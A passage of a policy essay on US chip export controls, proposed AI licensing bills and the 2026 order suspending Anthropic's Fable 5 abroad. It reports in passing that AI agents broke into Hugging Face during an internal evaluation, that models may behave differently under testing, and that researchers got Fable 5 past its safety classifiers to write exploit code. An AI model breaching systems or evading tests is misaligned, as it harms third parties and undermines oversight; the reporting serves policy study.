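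In 2023, BIS barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered renting. It now says the rule already restricted some rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this may surprise companies that thought they were acting lawfully.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew.

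The rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Separately, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies that file monthly reports are exempt from this requirement.

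Some companies reacted quickly to the rule. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. This suggests the rule can change behaviour, though Moonshot may find the computing power elsewhere. The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported.

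A serious project could also stay below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its 2024 model V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, the slower-connected version of the H100. A group of 758 H100s could do the same work in about five months. Copies of a finished model can also run in unconnected data centres, so a company might spread its rentals to stay below the threshold in each. BIS would then have to look at each customer's total use across many suppliers.

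### Proving where a chip is

Customs officers see a chip at the border, but a buyer in Singapore may send it on to China a month later. Location verification is meant to reveal this. In one version, each chip contains a secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. The signal can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

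d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

A slow connection can make a chip look further away than it is, so some honest owners would fail the check. A smuggler can't make the signal arrive sooner than the distance allows, but one who extracts the chip's key can respond from a different machine in Singapore. A disconnected chip doesn't respond at all, so investigators would know which chip was missing and who bought it, but not where it had gone.

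Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location checks to a chip's built-in software a well-defined technical problem and enforcing export controls a much messier one. Industry groups said tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Yet Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

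Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they wouldn't stop a customer in Beijing from renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it is supposed to be. Controls therefore need to cover rentals as well as the chips' location.

### The bills before Congress

Three measures in the annual defence bill would put more of these controls into law. Support for the measures grew in November 2026, after reports that US intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China. Beijing calls the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

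- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and restrict remote access to such chips. Eastland reports that the block would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe a permanent ban.
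- The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment. If negotiations fail, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies.

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three measures in the final package. Congress had not passed it as of 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance, but a year earlier Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure removed.

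### Have the controls held China back?

The evidence that controls have worked is strongest for hardware. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued in a December letter that limits on equipment and memory had kept Chinese companies from producing advanced AI chips at scale. The committee said that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had relied on chips it obtained illegally from Taiwan. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing production capacity at SMIC, the country's main chip manufacturer. The committee favours controls, but the behaviour of Chinese companies supports its account. They applied for licences, rented chips abroad and paid smugglers, which they would not need to do if domestic chips were good and plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips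 rather than money.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) take the opposite view in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that Chinese models now perform at or near the frontier for a fraction of the cost. They say the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. As evidence that this worked, they cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also called the controls a failure that helped Huawei, though Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake.

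The OpenRouter figures show that many customers like cheap Chinese models, but not how capable the best ones are. The narrowing gap is better evidence because it counts against any claim that controls would secure a lasting lead. But it doesn't show whether the gap would have narrowed faster without the controls.

The argument that the shortage caused the efficiency is even weaker. American developers with plenty of chips have also made their algorithms much more efficient, and Meta published open-weight models without being under an embargo. Some Chinese progress may also come from distillation. Still, a developer short of chips may fall behind in total output while learning to use each chip better, so both accounts could be partly right.

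Better data on computing power would help to tell them apart. If the controls work, Chinese developers should have fewer chips, including rented and smuggled ones, than they could otherwise afford. They should also pay more per hour of computing and find it harder to serve large numbers of users. Few companies publish these figures.

The November 2026 rental rule offers a better test, because it began on a known date and affected some developers more than others. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that rented computing power from foreign data centres with those that owned their chips, much as Dobkin and Nicosia compared drug markets before and after the DEA's closures. If access to chips is what limits these companies, renters should release later or weaker models than owners in 2027. If scarcity mainly spurs innovation, renters should start getting more performance than owners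 from each unit of computing power. Neither result would show whether, in the longer term, the controls lead China to build its own chip industry sooner.

### Domestic chips and old stock

China's own chips are still weaker than Nvidia's, but Tom's Hardware reports that people in the industry increasingly see Huawei's chips as good enough for many uses. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, apparently accepting less computing power now in exchange for more independence later. Selling China better chips may do little to slow its domestic industry, because the government can restrict imports itself.

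Controls on chipmaking equipment are harder to get around, since a Chinese substitute for an ASML machine could take many years to develop. The machines also need regular maintenance, so their owners continue to depend on the supplier. An early version of the Match Act would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version requires them to get American permission instead, so the strength of the control depends on how readily officials grant it.

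Chips that China already has will keep working for years, and better algorithms make them more useful. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now the same chips will be able to do what would take eight times as many today. At the recent pace, the largest developers would increase their training compute 25-fold over those two years, so the owner of the old chips would still fall further behind.

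A control can therefore slow a rival state but fail to keep a particular dangerous ability scarce. A project that needs 5,000 chips today would need about 600 in two years, which is below the rental threshold. BIS could lower the threshold, but exporters and data centres would then have to investigate many more small customers, most of whom have ordinary uses for the chips.

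## Can governments license the development and release of AI models?

Chip controls affect AI developers only through the hardware they use. A government could also require developers to get permission before they train a model or let people use it. The United States has no such law, although several bills in Congress propose partial versions. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023.

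### What a licence could cover

Aviation regulators approve the manufacturer, the design and each aircraft separately. An AI licence could likewise apply to the developer, the training run, the finished model or its release.

A developer's licence would depend on the company's security, staff and plans for accidents. Officials could stop all the company's work by revoking the licence, but they might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty. Licensing each training run would let them step in before a dangerous model exists, but they would have to judge an untested model mostly from the amount of computing power planned for it.

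Officials can test a finished model, although by then someone could steal its weights. A release licence could set the terms of access, for example by allowing a monitored online service but not a download. These terms matter because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers used it online.

A release licence does not cover a company's internal use of a model. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. One of the models involved had not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a release licence would not have applied to it.

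### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024).

In July, researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published "Frontier AI Regulation". They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread easily. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested licensing as one way to enforce the standards.

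Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley followed in September with a framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Hawley later introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

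### Falling costs and the few firms at the frontier

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the main practical case against licensing in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A malicious developer will not apply for a licence, so the government has to find unlicensed training by monitoring data centres. As a model gets cheaper to train, the government has to monitor smaller jobs with help from more countries, until too many people can afford to train the model for anyone to police them.

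They pointed out that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated that the true cost was below $1 million, because bulk buyers pay less.

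The best reply is that only a few firms can build frontier models at any one time. Falcon was well behind GPT-4, and the cost of training frontier models has since risen about 3.5-fold a year. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, says the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Inspectors can visit that few companies, all of which have customers and billions of dollars to lose.

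Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models is "perhaps" more feasible, but say it would gain a few years at most. A licence can still cover whichever models are newest, but each capability will become cheap enough for unlicensed developers to reproduce.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares those developers to pirate radio stations. In a Brookings essay, he describes one that the FCC shut down, a laptop connected to an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that free open-source models make "pirate AI" possible too. Enforcement would be harder for AI, because the FCC finds pirate stations by tracing their signals, and a model running on a private computer doesn't broadcast anything.

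### Who gains from a licence?

Wheeler also questions how licences affect the companies that hold them. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse and fair programming in return for theirs, but Wheeler says the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed while keeping its protection from competitors. He would create an AI regulator and set standards for every provider without requiring licences.

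His experience is a good reason to expect lobbying but weaker evidence that AI licences would create monopolies. Governments limit the number of radio licences because two nearby stations can't use the same frequency. AI licences could work like pilot certificates, which go to everyone who qualifies.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, worries more about political power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody could guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore end up allowing the public only a restricted service, not access to the model itself. The few people with full access would have a large advantage over everyone else, and outsiders would have a strong reason to steal the weights or seek influence over the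 licensing board.

High costs already concentrate frontier AI in a few companies, and Howard is right that licensing could make this worse, especially if it stopped developers from publishing weights. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would limit the board's power, though companies would still compete to influence it.

Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, because a model can't do harm until someone uses it. But developers also use models while building and testing them, and in the Hugging Face incident that testing harmed another company. Howard also argues that compute limits are unenforceable because volunteers could train a large model together on their gaming computers. That would be hard for a frontier model, because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links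 inside a data centre.

### What would an examiner test?

Regulators have no test for catastrophic AI risk comparable to the FAA's check that passengers can leave an aircraft in 90 seconds. Testers can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but if they fail to get that help, a more skilled user might still succeed. Test results are therefore better grounds for blocking a model than for declaring it safe. A model might also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

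The FRONTIER Act would judge a developer's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent examiners could easily disagree, because both the benefits and the risk depend on events that have never happened.

The bill would leave this judgement to private "independent verification organisations", which the Commerce Department would license. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, unlike the employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX while working for Boeing. The weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier, so a verifier could still lose business by being strict.

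Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants the government to review models itself, says outside testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument is fair for weapons, where the most useful test questions may be secret, but less persuasive for ordinary software failures, which private researchers can study just as well.

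### More than 700 approved models in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, they need approval before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025.

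The authorities are mainly concerned with the content of models' answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Percentages like these make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, but they would be a poor standard for help with a biological weapon, because one answer could be enough.

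China's experience shows that a government can run a large compulsory approval system for AI without limiting the market to a few incumbents. But the system has not made AI scarce. It exempts research and services that are not open to the Chinese public, and Chinese developers have published many of the world's leading open-weight models while it has been in force.

### Voluntary review in the United States

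President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got access. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk notes.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has argued that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice. The government also buys AI services, decides on chip exports and investigates companies, so a developer may feel unable to refuse a "voluntary" review. Such an informal licence could be worse for the developer than a formal one because it has no published criteria or clear right of appeal.

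Such pressure works only on companies that want the government's goodwill. A developer that neither has nor wants federal contracts could release its model without taking part, and the order would not let officials penalize it. Gottheimer and others in Congress therefore want mandatory rules.

### Three bills before Congress

The three main House bills differ in which models they cover, who would review them and when officials could act. None had passed by 4 December 2026.

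| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with extra duties for bigger companies | Foundation models that Commerce would define by regulation | More than $100 million of computing power, and at least $500 million in annual revenue from the system |
| Reviewer | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody before release; Homeland Security after an incident |
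| Power to stop release | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | None before release, but officials could order a shutdown after an incident |
| Status | In the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a rewrite under way | Referred to two committees after its introduction on 10 November | In the Homeland Security Committee |

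The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but not developers, who could release a model without prior approval. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

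The American AI Security Act is the closest of the three to a release licence. The NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from the open-ended delays that air-taxi makers complain about, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through without finishing its review.

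The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, a system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. An order would do little about a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies.

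The Hugging Face breach shows how much these details matter. Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "structured testing", so it might not apply to a breach that began in an internal evaluation. A pre-release review by the NSA might also have come too late. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use, but Commerce would have had to recognise an imminent catastrophic risk before it could intervene.

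Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with him, began reworking it. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only weaker state laws and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wanted that bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

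Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, with Democrats in control of both chambers, will have to start again. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban "superintelligence" permanently. But *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a final law. Trump still opposes measures that could hold the industry back.

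### How a dollar threshold loses coverage

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its training threshold in dollars, at the current US price of cloud computing. As that price falls, a developer can do more training without reaching the threshold. If chips keep improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, $100 million would buy about seven times as many computing operations in five years as it does today.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms also cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The cost of reproducing a capability therefore falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

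Suppose that $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations today, so that the dollar threshold and the FRONTIER Act's threshold start at the same point. A new model takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations and costs $800 million to train. Training an equally capable model in later years would take the following.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
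| 0 | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | $800 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | $192 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | $46 million | Barely | No |
| 3 | 0.36 × 10²⁶ | $11 million | No | No |

If a capability initially requires K times the threshold and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the requirement drops below the threshold after ln K / ln g years. With K = 8, this takes about a year and a half for the dollar threshold (g = 4.2) and two years for the operations threshold (g = 2.8). Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain, and across their range the dollar threshold would stop covering this capability after one to two years.

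Some strong models are already far below both thresholds. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, about an eighteenth of the dollar threshold. The run used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

The newest frontier models would stay above both thresholds, because the leading developers increase their training compute about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold can therefore still be used to supervise those developers, even as models with the abilities that first raised concern fall below it.

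Regulators could lower the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to update its definitions every year, considering both AI capabilities and the burden on small businesses. To keep covering the same capability, the department would have to divide the dollar threshold by about four each year, taking it from $100 million to roughly $100,000 after five years. The law would then apply to thousands of projects unless the revenue requirement excluded them.

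The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. The regulator would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which are reasons to lower a compute threshold meant to keep covering a given capability, but lowering it would take another act of Congress. The restriction protects small developers from an overambitious regulator, but it also leaves the regulator unable to respond if a cheap model turns out to be dangerous.

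### The effect on new entrants

The FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties to revenue and AI spending to spare newcomers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. Annual audits would begin only when the company had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both counted over three years. A company would need a licensed verifier once it passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

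The American AI Security Act might be harder on newcomers. An established company can keep selling its approved models during a 60-day review, but a start-up with a single product may have nothing to sell. But 60 days is short compared with the years aircraft makers sometimes wait for approval. A small company would probably suffer more from unclear rules or repeated reviews than from one review with a firm deadline.

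Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because revenue and spending are only rough guides to how dangerous a model is, and a small developer can build on an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by adding the computing power used for the original model to that used for later modifications. Its definition doesn't mention the computing power used to train a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation.

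### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The appeals panel in the Bernstein case objected to the encryption rules partly because they gave officials so much discretion and set no firm time limits. That decision is not binding, but a developer who wanted to publish weights could make the same argument.

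The comparison with Bernstein's program is imperfect. He wrote source code that other programmers could read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can interpret directly. But researchers publish and study weights much as they do code, and a rule against publishing them would restrict that research.

Even if weights are speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not any ideas it expressed. By this reasoning, a narrow rule against publishing weights that give substantial help with biological weapons would be much more likely to be upheld than a licence requirement for all large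 models.

Procedure would also matter. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system must provide quick decisions and prompt access to a court, and that the censor must bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar protections. They expire, the Commerce Secretary must justify them at a hearing, and the developer can challenge them in court. The American AI Security Act's deadlines would also help it withstand a court challenge.

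These objections are weakest against rules for online services. If a company runs the model on its own computers and charges for access, the government can regulate its security and safety practices without forbidding anyone to publish anything. Licensing therefore has a stronger legal basis when the developer can still cut off access than when licensing is used to stop the publication of weights, which nobody could later recall.

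## Can access to finished AI models be restricted?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can turn customers away, so a government can restrict access by telling the developer whom to serve. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of the world's most capable models, then lifted the order 18 days later. A government can also limit who may download a model's weights, and which websites and cloud companies may host them.

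### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

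The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Its other models stayed online.

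Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic wanted its models back, so an independent test would be more convincing. But if the company is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone. Officials may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one that gave users access to Mythos-level hacking ability.

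On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

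In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". President Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but within a month his administration had stopped a release and then approved it.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

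Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review explains that the letter imposed a licence requirement under the export regulations by informing the company that it needed a licence. Commerce often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular foreign customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

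Restricting foreign access to a hosted model is legally difficult because the weights stay on the company's computers, and a user in Paris who sends a question gets back only text. An article in Lawfare argues that it is far from clear that this counts as an export, although an answer that helped someone attack a computer system might count as controlled "technology". On that view, the government would have a stronger case for restricting certain answers than for restricting all foreign use, provided that the company's filters worked. The question remained unsettled when the order was lifted.

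The government's motive is also unclear. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic, although they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

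Nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them will have become citizens, so the order would have excluded a smaller share, but it still barred some engineers from using a model they had helped build. It also would not have stopped American criminals from using the model.

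### Did the order help GLM-5.2?

On 13 June the Beijing company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, opened its model GLM-5.2 to subscribers. Three days later, according to Inc. Russia, it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. In the same few days Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of these three announcements was a coincidence.

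The dates are well established, but they don't show that the order caused the releases. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and a model that size can't be trained overnight. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese report from the morning of 14 June, says that Zhipu had let some subscribers start testing it a couple of days earlier. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 a.m. on 13 June, Beijing time, so the testing probably began first. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says more cautiously that the Chinese releases came "at almost exactly the same time" as the order.

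The order may have brought the launch forward by a few days, and it gave competitors a sales pitch, as Sakana's slogan shows. It may also have helped lift Zhipu's shares, which closed 32.8% higher on 15 June. vc.ru's *Китайская Z.ai выпустила открытую ИИ-модель GLM-5.2* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that attributed the rise partly to the American restrictions, but a strong new model could have raised the price on its own.

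It is harder to say whether customers switched. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the suspension had raised concerns about relying on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and claim a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. A foreign bank would have good reason to worry about a supplier whose service Washington can suddenly cut off. However, Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter had been rising since late 2024, so that growth alone is not evidence that the order had an effect. A sharp rise just after 12 June, especially among customers outside the United States, would be better evidence.

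Fable 5's users could also still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closer substitute than GLM-5.2. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 69.7 to 48.9 on NL2Repo and by 26 to 13 on SWE-Marathon, which test long programming tasks. On more ordinary work, GLM-5.2 nearly matched the older Opus 4.7. The software company Snowflake gave it 103 data-handling tasks, and it completed 66% within three attempts, compared with 67% for Opus 4.7. It used about twice as many tokens but cost 48% less per session. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 may simply have wanted to save money.

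### Withdrawing a service and recalling a file

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a user? | The developer or cloud company | Nobody, once the user has the file |
| Who can see how people use it? | The company running it | Only the person running it |
| Can the developer improve the safeguards? | Yes, for every user at once | Only in new versions, which users can ignore |
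| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes, within hours | No |
| What does the user need? | An account and an internet connection | The file and enough computing power |

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 depend on the company hosting the model itself. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it could add the new classifier to every conversation. If researchers found a serious danger in GLM-5.2, Zhipu could publish a safer version, but existing copies of the old one would still work.

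Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone equal access to it. GLM-5.2's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary hard drive can store them, but holding them in memory at that precision takes at least nineteen 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Most people therefore use large open models through a cloud company, which can cut them off. But the users a government would most want to exclude, such as well-funded criminal groups and foreign intelligence services, can afford their own hardware.

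### Should governments restrict open weights?

The best argument for restricting the publication of model weights is that publication can't be undone. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. For weights, the obvious chokepoint is the developer, before publication.

Open models also have substantial benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a researcher can examine how it works. Customers don't depend on a single supplier or on that supplier's government. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

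An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by making developers verify their users, while doing little about domestic misuse. A second article there accepts that export controls can gain time but questions whether they can determine who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt models. This second objection is strong if the goal is a permanent American lead, but weaker if the goal is to keep one dangerous ability from spreading for a year while companies fix their software.

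Blocking the release of a model does little to reduce the danger if an equally capable one is already free to download. The first release at a given level of capability matters a great deal, so reviewing individual models makes more sense than banning open weights in general.

### What a ban would have to cover

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Constitutional objections aside, the easiest part would be stopping American companies from publishing their models. But many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American ban can't stop a Chinese company from publishing them in China.

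Congress could ban American websites from hosting the model files and American cloud companies from running the models. That would affect many people, since Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon Web Services. But people could still download the models from foreign websites or use copies on private computers, as they could with encryption software in the 1990s. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to ban modified models. Banning every model derived from a Chinese one would put the United States at odds with Singapore, a friendly country whose national model is built on Qwen.

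A ban on American hosting would probably still restrict most users, by deterring respectable companies and making the largest models less convenient for everyone else. It would do much less against a hostile state, which would not rent its computing power from an American company such as Amazon.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States has not banned open weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models.

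China's policy on open models is less settled than its companies' open releases suggest. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and then for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both and had not decided how to balance them. Open releases have put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and undercut expensive American services. Such releases also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

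Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to do so. A joint American and British assessment had judged that the leading Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber abilities, which may help explain why Beijing had not yet intervened.

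On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI.

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
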